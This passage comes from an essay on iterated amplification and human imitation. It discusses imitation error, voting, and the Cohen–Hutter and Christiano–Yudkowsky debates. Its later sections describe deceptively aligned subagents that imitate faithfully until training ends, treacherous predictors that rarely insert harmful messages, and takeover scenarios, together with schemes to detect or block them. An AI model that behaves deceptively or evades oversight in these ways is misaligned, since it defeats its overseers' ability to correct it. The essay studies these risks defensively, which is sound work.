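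The raters' mistake is more likely to carry over. If people judge H' by whether its transcripts read like H's, they may approve a model that has H's checklist and tone but combines the replies differently. To catch this, builders would have to give H and H' the same questions and replies and compare their decisions. The twin studies make this comparison for survey answers, but not for splitting questions and combining replies.

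### Training a model on its own longer work

Some researchers have let a model do all the work that H and X share, and trained it on the results. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave a Google language model questions without answers. The model reasoned through each question several times, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to its most common answer. Its accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

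This resembles a round of iterated amplification, with the repeated reasoning as the amplified system and the training as distillation. One commenter pointed out that the analogy holds to the extent that the original model simulates a human, and thought it gave skeptics a chance to look for failures by experiment. But if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the mistake wins the vote, and training makes it more common.

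Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, came closer to H's job of splitting questions. In one test, a model judged a chatbot's reply by listing criteria, applying each one separately and merging the results. They then trained the model to give the merged verdict directly, which improved its direct verdicts. The same approach failed on math problems that need step-by-step reasoning, which fits the earlier warning that a model can't always compress a long process into a single step.

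Later work relied more on checkable answers. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 to reason at length by rewarding correct final answers to math and coding problems. These rewards serve the same purpose as the game result in AlphaZero's training. R1 started from a language model, as the position claims, but the rewards then favored any reasoning that reached the right answer, whether or not a person would reason that way. R1 is therefore good evidence that language models can start self-improvement, but much weaker evidence that the process preserves human judgment on questions nobody can check.

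### Copying someone who keeps learning

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth proposes basing alignment on imitation. The proposal starts from brain emulation. If someone scanned a person's brain and ran it faster on a computer, the copy would be more capable than the original and would probably still care about the same things. Nobody can do this yet, so Wyeth suggests that a program could gradually learn to copy the person by predicting what they do.

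Wyeth accepts Yudkowsky's point that predicting a person is harder than simulating one. One run of a simulation produces one thing the person might do, but training requires the probability of what the person actually did, and estimating that could take many runs. If the person's next action is certain, the two tasks are equally hard, because one run is enough. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make each action much easier to predict. The recordings would become increasingly outdated as training went on, so that the learner couldn't just detect a choice the person had already made.

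His plan is to train the imitator from scratch, so that it probably wouldn't start out much smarter than the person. He warns strongly against the shortcut of fine-tuning a large existing language model. One commenter was instead building approximate copies of people by giving a language model a very long prompt, and called the results of their own work surprisingly good.

A critic of Wyeth's proposals objected that copying what people do doesn't copy how they learn over weeks and months. The critic imagined a language model that studies the complete record of AlphaZero's progress at chess from beginner to grandmaster, a rating of about 2500. The critic was confident that this model couldn't then improve by itself to a rating of 3500 with no further changes to its parameters. AlphaZero improves by playing games and updating its network, and imitating its play at every stage doesn't reproduce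 that process. In the critic's view, a person who spends months coming to understand a new field also changes in a way that a trained imitator doesn't.

Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. He thought the chess version could work if the imitator had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero. Another commenter sketched how a language model might do something similar for Go. The model would write out about 200 possible positions, estimate the value of each, correct its estimate of the original position, and train on the correction.

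The critic answered that adding a separate way of learning would restore the ability but remove the reason for trusting the copy. For example, a program that learned Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then trained to raise its score. Wyeth replied that he meant a copy trained only to imitate, which would learn new things as the person would. He conceded that his proposal couldn't be fully carried out yet, because imitation isn't faithful enough and the copies wouldn't handle unfamiliar situations well enough.

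This objection is more serious for Wyeth's long-running copy than for H', because a decision episode lasts minutes or hours and X is supposed to gain new knowledge through the rounds of training. H does learn over weeks, such as which kinds of reply from X to distrust, but fresh transcripts can pass these lessons on to H', so H' doesn't have to learn as H does. Subjects that take months to understand are still a problem, as in Christiano's puzzle about the relativity textbook.

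### Research mathematics before survey answers

If exact imitation is harder than superior ability, as Yudkowsky argued, AI systems should outdo people before they can copy them exactly, and so far they have. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In July 2025, the best score on an earlier version of the set was about 5%. But the twins in the study by Peng and colleagues correlated only weakly with their humans, even when they ran on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. None of the fidelity studies tested Astra, so this compares the ability of one model with the fidelity of others.

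The order fits Yudkowsky's claim, but it doesn't show that an exact copier would have to be superintelligent. Astra's developers were trying to solve problems, not copy survey respondents. The twins also lacked information, since 500 answers may not determine the next one, and people don't always repeat their answers after two weeks. But Hu and colleagues found that models with more knowledge predicted people better. The models' performance at predicting people had a 0.94 correlation with their performance on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that good imitation takes considerable ability.

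Imitation can also produce better answers by being inexact. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* points out that the average of several people's answers has a smaller error than those people have on average. If one person guesses that a bus line will cost $8 million, another guesses $12 million and the true cost is $10 million, a model that always predicts the average is exactly right, even though neither person gave that answer. The twins' answers varied too little in much the same way, which can make them better advisers even though it makes them less accurate copies.

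Of the three senses in which a copy can match H, the evidence is strongest for equal ability. Language models can split many questions and combine the replies, and on some tasks they far outdo people, though Astra's score doesn't show that it can judge a transit plan. Their answers don't have the same distribution as one person's or a population's, except approximately in narrow settings such as some of Centaur's experiments. These studies didn't measure trustworthiness. A builder could use a language model in place of H today and begin the first round. X would then learn from that model's judgment, and H would influence X only as far as the transcripts had changed how the model decides.

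## How much an imperfect copy can get wrong

Language models differ from the people they imitate, so anyone who uses one as H' needs to know which differences matter. In the essay on Arbital about the block-stacking robot, Christiano considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

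Christiano thinks some objections to the copycat are easy to answer. A person and a robot have different bodies, but the person can operate the robot by remote control, so both choose from the same actions. The person may be bad at the task, but the system can copy the person working with another AI, as X does in iterated amplification. The objection he takes most seriously is that a copy may be unable to do what the person does, and then it isn't clear which of its possible actions best imitates the person.

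### Why the robot does best by failing

In the example, the person stacks the blocks quickly in 95% of trials and fails in 5%, while the robot can only stack them slowly or fail. Let P(a) be the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the robot does. The KL divergence from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a))

KL(P‖Q) is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL(Q‖P) usually has a different value because it weights each action by how often the robot takes it.

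KL(P‖Q) is infinite for every version of this robot because the person often stacks quickly and the robot never does. We can still compare the versions by giving a floor probability of 0.001 to any action the second distribution rules out and subtracting it from that distribution's most common action.

| Robot's behavior | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 6.36 | 3.00 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 6.51 | 6.51 |
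| Always stacks slowly | 6.71 | 6.91 |

The robot that always fails has the lowest divergence in both columns. In the first, the person's fast stacks contribute 6.51 whatever the robot does. The robot can lower the total only by making the person's other action, failing, as probable as possible. In the second column, the robot pays heavily for each slow tower because the person almost never builds one. (With the floor in place, the exact optimum there is to fail 98% of the time.)

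The first column applies to imitative amplification. Maximizing J_I, the imitation objective given earlier, is the same as minimizing KL(P‖p_θ), because the two differ only by a quantity that training can't change.

Other measures also favor a robot that fails. The chance that the robot and the person do the same thing in a trial is 5% if the robot always fails, and lower if it sometimes succeeds. A discriminator can identify every slow tower as the robot's, but it will sometimes mistake a failure for the person's, so training against it pushes the robot toward failing. The effect on the discriminator's accuracy is small, though. From a single trial, it can guess correctly 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails only 5% of the time.

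A commenter suggested the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a slow tower counts as 1 unit away from a fast one and a collapsed pile as 10 units away. The robot that always fails is 9.5 units from the person, and the robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time is 0.95 units away. The robot people want is now the closer one, but somebody has to decide the distances between outcomes. The commenter recognized that this is hard for written answers. For example, two transit recommendations that differ only by the word "not" are almost identical letter by letter but have opposite meanings.

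### Copying a person and copying a growing team

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, didn't see why a good sequence predictor would fail to do what people want. He had in mind one that considers many hypotheses about how a person acts and gives more weight to those that predict well. He thought such an imitator could fail if it had too few examples or approximated ideal prediction badly, but would otherwise learn to do everything the person does that it is capable of learning. He thought that complaining that it should simply solve the task amounted to wishing for a safe general AI, which would make the imitator unnecessary.

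Cohen also described a predictor that asks a real person to choose the next action whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount, ε, from the answer. The amount it expects to learn is the average divergence of its hypotheses from its overall prediction, with each hypothesis weighted by its current probability. If one hypothesis describes the person exactly and has probability w, that hypothesis alone contributes w times its divergence. So whenever the predictor acts without asking,

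KL(person‖predictor) < ε / w

With ε = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the divergence is below 0.01. But if no hypothesis describes the person, w is zero, so the bound is useless. This is the case for the robot, because none of the policies it can carry out includes a fast stack.

Christiano later clarified that his essay was mostly about imitating an amplified system. This removes much of the disagreement. H' copies one person doing a narrow job, and a large enough model trained on enough transcripts might do that well. But X has to copy the whole amplified system, which becomes more capable every round, so X will eventually fall behind if it stays the same size.

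X could then fail in the same way as the robot. Suppose the amplified system answers 95% of hard transit questions with a long, careful comparison and replies "I can't tell" to the rest. If X can't produce comparisons of that quality, it may maximize its likelihood by answering "I can't tell" every time. A rougher comparison would be more useful, but the amplified system never gives one, so X isn't rewarded for giving one.

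A participant in the discussion listed several reasons a model might not learn a behavior that is open to it, including too little capacity, too little data and training that gets stuck. Any of these could also affect H', which is a model of one person.

Another participant worried that an imitator would waste its capacity on a person's irrelevant quirks. Cohen expected most of the remaining errors to be about these quirks, because the task determines most of what a person does at work. He also doubted that moderate errors about a person's values would be catastrophic, since a model that represented the person as indifferent to human life would be extremely inaccurate. This argument is good for the copy's typical behavior but much weaker for something the copy does once in a thousand answers.

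### Fooling a discriminator or predicting the answer

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, by Jessica Taylor, compares two ways to train a system to write whole answers as a person would. The first trains the system to fool a discriminator, as in Christiano's game with Hugh and Arthur. The second requires the system to represent a probability distribution over answers, and scores it by the log of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Taylor calls this "retrodiction", because the system must be able to show afterwards that the answer was likely.

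Sudoku shows the advantage of a discriminator. Suppose H always solves the puzzles and the imitator can't. A discriminator that checks the rows, columns and boxes will immediately distinguish the imitator's answers from H's, so the builders know that the imitator is failing. A likelihood score is harder to interpret, because the low probability that the imitator gives H's solution could also mean that H is unpredictable. The builders can rule that out for Sudoku because each puzzle has one solution, but they don't know how predictable H's transit recommendations should be.

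An imitator can learn to correct only the differences that its discriminator can detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that if the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong. The same limit applies to their other example, hidden messages in cat pictures.

Likelihood training penalizes an imitator for hiding messages in its pictures, even if nobody can find them. H's pictures vary randomly in color, and the imitator has to give each variation the right share of its probability. If it puts half of its probability on pictures with messages, it has only half left for the pictures H actually draws, which raises its loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, on nearly every one.

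But the penalty is tiny if messages are rare. An imitator that hides a message in one picture out of a thousand, and otherwise draws exactly as H does, loses only about 0.001 per picture. The penalty is just as small for any answer that H would never give, if the imitator gives it as rarely. If H' gives such an answer to one question in a thousand, it will give about 10,000 of them over ten million training questions.

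KL(Q‖P) would be infinite for this H', so in principle it would expose the problem. But computing it requires knowing how likely H was to give each answer H' wrote, and nobody knows that. H's transcripts record only what H did, so a very good likelihood on them limits how often H' departs from H but not how bad each departure is.

### What it costs to compute a likelihood

Taylor's main concern about likelihood training is how much computation it requires. If a person's behavior is easy to imitate, an imitator can always score well with a discriminator by imitating it. The imitator isn't guaranteed to score well on likelihood, because producing an answer can be much easier than calculating how probable it was.

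Suppose H picks two large prime numbers at random and writes down only their product. An imitator can easily do the same. But to show that a particular product was likely, it has to establish that the number is the product of two such primes, and no one knows a fast way to factor large numbers. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar limit on variational autoencoders, models that learn to reconstruct the hidden choices behind an example. These models can efficiently imitate a person only with "reversible" algorithms, whose results can be traced back to the choices that produced them.

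Language models avoid much of this difficulty by writing one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y = (y₁, …, yₙ) to question Q is the product of these:

p(y|Q) = p(y₁|Q) · p(y₂|Q, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|Q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.36 and a log-likelihood of about −1.02. The model writes an answer by drawing each token using the same probabilities. So it provides both an exact likelihood for training and the low-compute samples that iterated amplification needs.

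This doesn't solve the problem with the primes. The model can easily compute the probability it gives to a product, but to give a good one it would have to predict each next digit without having the primes. It could write down two primes first and then multiply them, but the probability of the product alone would then be a sum over all the notes that could have led to it, which again takes a lot of computation. A model that reasons at length before answering has the same problem. Transcripts of H help because they include the subquestions, but they leave out whatever H thought between subquestions.

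### Thirty-one steps at 99%

During likelihood training, a model predicts each token from the preceding words that H wrote. In use, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes.

The permutation question σ⁶³(x) takes 31 episodes when every part of the tree is worked out separately. If a copy of H handles each episode correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the result, the final answer is right with probability 0.99³¹, or about 73%. With twenty levels of halving, there are 1,048,575 episodes, and the same copy has almost no chance of success. To succeed 90% of the time, a copy could make only about one error in ten million episodes.

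Distillation doesn't remove these errors if X copies its training data exactly. An answer about σ³¹ depends on 15 episodes, so it is right about 86% of the time. An answer about σ⁶³ depends on two of those answers and one more step, so it is again right about 73% of the time (0.86² × 0.99).

X can do better than its data if the errors are random, because the wrong answers are then scattered and X may learn the rule that explains the rest. If H' makes the same error every time, the error looks like part of the rule, and X learns it.

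Many of H's questions have no right answer, and for those an error means a departure from what H would have done. KL divergence is a convenient measure of this because it adds up over steps. If H' has a divergence of 0.01 from H at every step, as in the example of Cohen's bound, the total over 31 steps is 0.31. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the probability of any outcome differs by less than 40 percentage points. The real difference may be much smaller, but a small divergence at each step doesn't guarantee a faithful result.

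### How errors grow in practice

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors are independent. They gave language models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models didn't have to plan or remember any facts. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have completed 15 turns without a mistake in 86% of runs.

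The models became less accurate over successive turns, partly because their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors, and found that the models were less accurate on turn 100 when the record contained more. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models trained to reason before answering were not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also improved accuracy.

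This is a good reason to keep H' on short episodes with a fresh start each time. When the models had to add up many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in every ten thousand steps. These numbers change quickly. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

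In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a small open model from OpenAI compute MD5, a formula that turns any text into a 32-character code. This took 196 calls to simple tools, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, about 14% of runs should succeed. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 were correct (62%). Another 71 runs produced no code, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Counting all 71 as failures gives a success rate of 20%.

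In a second version, another model did the arithmetic in place of the tools. It answered each step three times, and taking the majority answer corrected most of its errors. But the model directing the work, which is the role H' has in iterated amplification, still lost track of the numbers, and correcting all of the arithmetic didn't fix the runs where that happened.

### Voting on every step

Copies of H' can check one another in the same way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. It takes 1,048,575 moves, the same as the number of episodes in a tree with twenty levels of halving. They made a separate call for each move and showed the model only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They sampled several answers and accepted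 the first to get three votes ahead of every other. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong.

If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, an answer that has to lead by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 2, all 31 steps of the permutation question succeed 99.7% of the time, up from 73%. With k = 4, all 1,048,575 steps succeed about 99% of the time. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of four takes about four calls per step, which is well within the twentyfold slowdown that Yudkowsky would accept.

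In the experiment, Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, made every move correctly. This is strong evidence that small random errors needn't ruin a very long process. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and every step had one correct answer.

Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a copy is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers accuracy to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%.

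Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12, its success rate with voting was only 16%, because the model kept voting for the same wrong moves.

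Having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed improved the results. If a bad move led to a contradiction later, the model could choose another. The experiment also combined predictions that started from neighboring positions. This raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56%. Different models tended to fail on different moves, which suggests that H' should be a mixture of models rather than many copies of one.

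Checks of this kind work best when the plan is already correct, but H' has to make the plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models at tasks such as using websites and databases. As the tasks got longer, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions came to dominate the failures. If H' never asks how a transit plan will affect people who can't drive, voting on the answers to its other questions won't add the missing one. Copies could also vote on how to split the task, and Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from this on multiplying large numbers. But two copies will rarely word a question about a transit plan the same way, so the vote would need a way to decide which questions count as the same.

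Voting also makes H' more consistent than H, and therefore less like H, on judgments where H is divided. Suppose H would put passenger comfort ahead of cost 60% of the time. A single sample from a perfect copy does the same, but if voting continues until one answer leads by three, the winner puts comfort first 77% of the time, and with a lead of ten, 98%. The remark in Yudkowsky's example, which a person makes once in a hundred rounds, would almost never survive a vote. The added consistency is fine for a task like halving an exponent.

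Comparing copies with one another won't expose a mistake they all make, so the builders have to compare them with H. If the mistake affects one episode in ten thousand, they need about 30,000 fresh episodes of H for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a minute each, that is 500 hours of work, and the check still fails if nobody recognizes the mistake when it appears.

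## Whether a capable imitator can be trusted before the method starts

The copying errors considered so far are accidents, such as H' lacking a skill, missing a habit or losing track of a number. A system that imitated H for reasons of its own could wait to depart from H until nobody was checking. Yudkowsky's worst outcome, in which the method kills its builders, depends on a strong imitator being such a system.

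### Copying the planner along with the plan

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues in three steps that copying people could produce one.

1. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict the decisions will probably learn something close to the planning.
2. It won't learn exactly the planning that people do.
3. It may therefore end up with a planning process that serves other ends. Such a process would probably adopt instrumental goals, which are goals like gaining resources that help with almost anything else, and it could be dangerous.

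Krueger's example is a person who plans only a certain distance ahead or wants only a limited amount of something. The model might learn the planning without these limits. H may want a bus network that works well for twenty years on a fixed budget, while the copy looks for ways to increase ridership forever, however much money it takes.

Krueger was unsure how much this matters. The person may have used information that the model doesn't have, so the model's solution could look very different. Its mistakes may also be fairly harmless, and builders could choose a kind of model that isn't suited to planning.

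Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this argument and five others. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

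One reader objected that nobody knows what a person would do with sudden power over everyone else, and that some people would surely abuse it. This is a fair point about tyranny, but the imitator would first have to gain that power, which no person has done.

However, the argument applies only to H', the part of iterated amplification that copies a person. X copies the amplified system, which after many rounds is supposed to do things no person has ever done. The human record is then much weaker evidence about what a good copy of that system would do. Safety in Cohen and Hutter's sense also only rules out extinction, so a safe imitator could still be a bad substitute for H.

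Cohen and Hutter take Krueger's point to be that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple rules may learn the wrong one. They reply that the rule has to fit all the data, and even very thorough people, such as the makers of ever smaller computer chips, don't take over the world first to make sure they succeed. A model that copied people in most situations and planned without limit in a few would be more complicated than one that copied people throughout.

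This reply is convincing for a model that has learned from many kinds of human behavior, but less so for one trained only on H's transcripts. If each episode lasts a minute, a planner that looks an hour ahead may write the same subquestions as one that looks ahead forever, so the transcripts can't distinguish them. This is a reason to start from a language model, whose training text includes many people who stopped when they had done enough.

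Krueger's original post also relies more on the copy being approximate than on perfect planning being simple. Cohen and Hutter consider a similar worry, that a learner might settle on a nearly correct explanation. They answer that training favors explanations that fit the data better, so an advanced learner will probably make the small change that improves the fit. But this works only if the change improves some prediction that is tested during training.

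In 2023 Yudkowsky made the related point that anything able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. An imitator may work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, but no computers get made until something sends those emails. The routine would be dangerous if it used a different goal and treated the memory of its own computer as something to act on, but there is no reason for it to do so when simulating a person.

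H' affects the world because X trains on its answers. But if H' writes a plan only because H would have written it, the plan is no worse than H's own.

### A planner that waits for training to end

A worse possibility is that a model predicts people well because doing so serves a goal of its own. Hubinger and four coauthors called this "deceptive alignment" in 2019, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to an imitator. In their version, training produces a subagent, a part of the network that chooses actions to reach some goal. The subagent has worked out that it is part of a program on Earth, that poor predictions will lead training to change it, and that people will later use the program. It therefore predicts people faithfully during training, which makes its training record look the same as an honest imitator's, and acts on its goal once training ends.

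Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, not imitation, and that the paper claims only that deception might happen. They then dispute two steps of the argument.

One consideration is what the subagent knows about its situation. Training keeps a part of the network only if it helps predict people. To help, the subagent has to know how its choices affect the current computation, but it doesn't need to know that they affect anything afterward, and it has never observed such effects. A model of the world in which its influence ends with the computation is simpler and fits everything it has seen.

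They answer an older argument by Yudkowsky in the same way. A good predictor has to decide what to think about, and he suggested that whatever makes those decisions might realize it could predict better if it controlled humanity.

This reply is weaker for iterated amplification than for a model that trains once on a fixed set of text, because X's earlier answers influence its later training data through H and H'. A subagent that recognized traces of its own behavior in that data might predict slightly better, and Cohen and Hutter's argument would then no longer explain why training shouldn't produce that knowledge.

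The other disputed step is whether the subagent would survive training. To predict people, the network needs a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's output every time. Cohen and Hutter write that "a rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the subagent with a fixed "yes", or use its parameters for something that improves the predictions. The subagent can't prevent this, because it has only one acceptable action and so can't steer how training changes it.

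Cohen and Hutter expect a similar result even if the two parts share all their parameters. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording, then trains only on pictures and gradually gets worse at recordings. They say the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

It is a good argument against a subagent that contributes nothing. But if planning helps with hard predictions, for instance by choosing what to consider, training may keep the planner because it improves them. Cohen and Hutter would then have to rely on their other reply, that the planner wouldn't understand its effects on the outside world. Their argument also doesn't show how quickly training would remove the subagent, and a real training run may stop before it is gone.

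### Catching a predictor that cheats once in a million

If the builders can't rule out an unfaithful predictor, they might still catch one by comparing its answers with people's. In the 2018 exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky recalls a scheme Christiano once described. The builders train a million predictors, diverse enough that at least one aims only to predict faithfully. They find cases where the predictors disagree, get a real person's answer, and drop the predictors that do badly.

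Yudkowsky estimated how many human answers this would take. He imagined an amplified system that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which are open to attack. If an unfaithful predictor gave a harmful alternative a one-in-a-million probability at each of those billion, it would insert about 1,000 harmful messages in one run of the system.

The predictor has to take that millionth from the messages a person might really send. It therefore gives each real message only 0.999999 times the probability that a faithful predictor gives it. Every time a person supplies a real message, the unfaithful predictor's odds relative to the faithful one shrink by the same factor. After n samples, they have been multiplied by

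(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

After a million samples this is 1/e, or about 0.37. After seven million it is 1/1,097, which gives Yudkowsky's odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the predictor.

He then doubled the number to 14 million samples. If all million predictors make risky bets, about a thousand of them can gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage by luck, and cancelling that advantage takes another seven million samples. He suspected that the builders would need the full 14 million for each bad predictor they wanted to remove.

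In his version, each sample is a day of one person's thinking, so 14 million samples would take about 56,000 working years. H' copies a much smaller job. At one minute per episode, 14 million samples would take about 117 working years. H could answer every training question directly in 83 years, so H' would save no human work if it needed that many samples.

Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would probably be enough, no matter how rarely the predictor cheated. He called it a tricky math problem and gave no proof. He was more worried about the computation needed to run so many predictors, and he had become pessimistic about representing a large collection of them efficiently. By then he preferred methods that inspect or verify a single model.

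Yudkowsky's estimate is for exposing the unfaithful predictor, but the builders could just block its harmful messages without exposing it. Suppose they run it beside a faithful predictor and give every message the lower of the two probabilities. A harmful message that the faithful predictor rules out is then never sent. The probabilities now add up to 0.999999, and with the remaining one-in-a-million probability the system asks a person. Over a billion vulnerable messages, it asks about 1,000 times.

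Blocking can compare two predictors without a table of every possible message. Yudkowsky couldn't see how to avoid such tables, which would take an impossible amount of computation. The system can draw one message from the first predictor and keep it with a chance equal to the second predictor's probability for that message divided by the first's (or always, if the second's is higher). If it rejects the message, it asks a person. Language models can supply these probabilities when they answer without hidden reasoning.

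### Asking the human when predictors disagree

Taylor and colleagues described the general problem in 2016. They retell a story about a US Army program that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny from cloudy days. A better system would keep every hypothesis that fits its data, detect that the data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and request guidance. Most existing guarantees for such systems assumed either very simple hypotheses or new cases that resembled the old ones. The second assumption fails for H', because X keeps changing.

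Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved guarantees that don't need either assumption. Their imitator works as follows.

1. It starts with a list of candidate models of the person. Each has a weight that represents how plausible it is, and the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the person acts, the models that predicted the action well gain weight and the others lose it.
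3. The imitator takes a model seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The builders choose α, and a smaller α lets more models in.
4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it.
5. It uses the remaining probability to ask the person.

Suppose there are two top models of H. One predicts that H will ask about cost with probability 70% and about comfort with probability 30%. The other predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator asks about cost 60% of the time and comfort 30% of the time, and leaves the decision to H the other 10%.

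Cohen and colleagues tested this on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each restaurant has four yes-or-no features, such as a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 531,441 candidate models. A client quits when the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked the agent an average of 487 times and no client quit.

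Their theorems are about what happens in the long run. Let w be the starting weight of the model that matches the person exactly. With probability at least 1 − α/w, this model always remains among the top ones. Let θₜ be the probability that the imitator asks at step t, and |A| the number of possible actions. Then the expected total of the cubes has a limit:

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The imitator may never stop querying the person, but its queries must become less and less frequent, or the total would be infinite. While the true model remains among the top models, any event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. A good likelihood on H's transcripts can't guarantee this.

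The limit in the guarantee is far too large to be useful. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, the true model stays among the top models with a probability of at least 99%. But even with only two possible actions, the limit on the total is about 4.8 quadrillion, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any project could last. The travel agency did much better than this limit, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a tighter one is possible.

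A more basic problem is the assumption that some model on the list matches the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, and hope that a close match would also keep bad events unlikely. For H', the assumption requires one of the candidates to be the exact imitator that Yudkowsky thought would have to be superintelligent. The assumption is more reasonable if H's job is very small, as with the halving rule or the overseer who answers only a billion common questions.

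### How many bad predictors there are

Cohen announced the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), posted under the name michaelcohen on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Christiano replied there with a difficult case. Suppose only one of N models of the person is right, and there are N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one bad model predicts a wrong action and all the other models predict the correct one. The imitator can never determine whether the one model that differs is the right one, so it has to query the person every time.

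This is about one question per bad model, which agrees with what Christiano said in 2018. The total is still enormous if there are enormous numbers of bad models. If the models start with equal weights, the number of questions is 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

Cohen found the case unrealistic because he expected most wrong models to fail early. He thought at least half of the models more plausible than the correct one would mispredict any ordinary paragraph of text, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, the important quantity is the weight of the treacherous models relative to that of the correct one.

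Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a method that makes this comparison explicit. It assumes that the person always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. Let δ be the least weight that the correct model could start with, and ε the most that all the treacherous models could have together. The system answers "yes" if the surviving models that predict "yes" outweigh the others by more than ε, because the treacherous models can't have decided the result. It does the same for "no", and it also answers without asking if every surviving model agrees. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly

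log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If the treacherous models have a tenth of the weight and the correct one has a thousandth, the number of questions is about 100. Christiano accepted the result for people who never vary their answers. He expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ for people who do.

He also gave a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he didn't find it surprising that the shortest honest model might need 100 more bits than the shortest treacherous one. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter. A treacherous model has to compute both the right answer and when to betray people, so the part that computes the answer should be simpler on its own. This is close to the argument about the rock that he later made with Hutter. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program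 can write out a much longer one and then run it.

Neither of them could measure this ratio. Christiano also doubted that efficient learning algorithms would keep many candidates, because a search for a neural network usually finds and runs only one. He estimated that running even ten candidates could make the method too slow.

### Prediction with and without reinforcement

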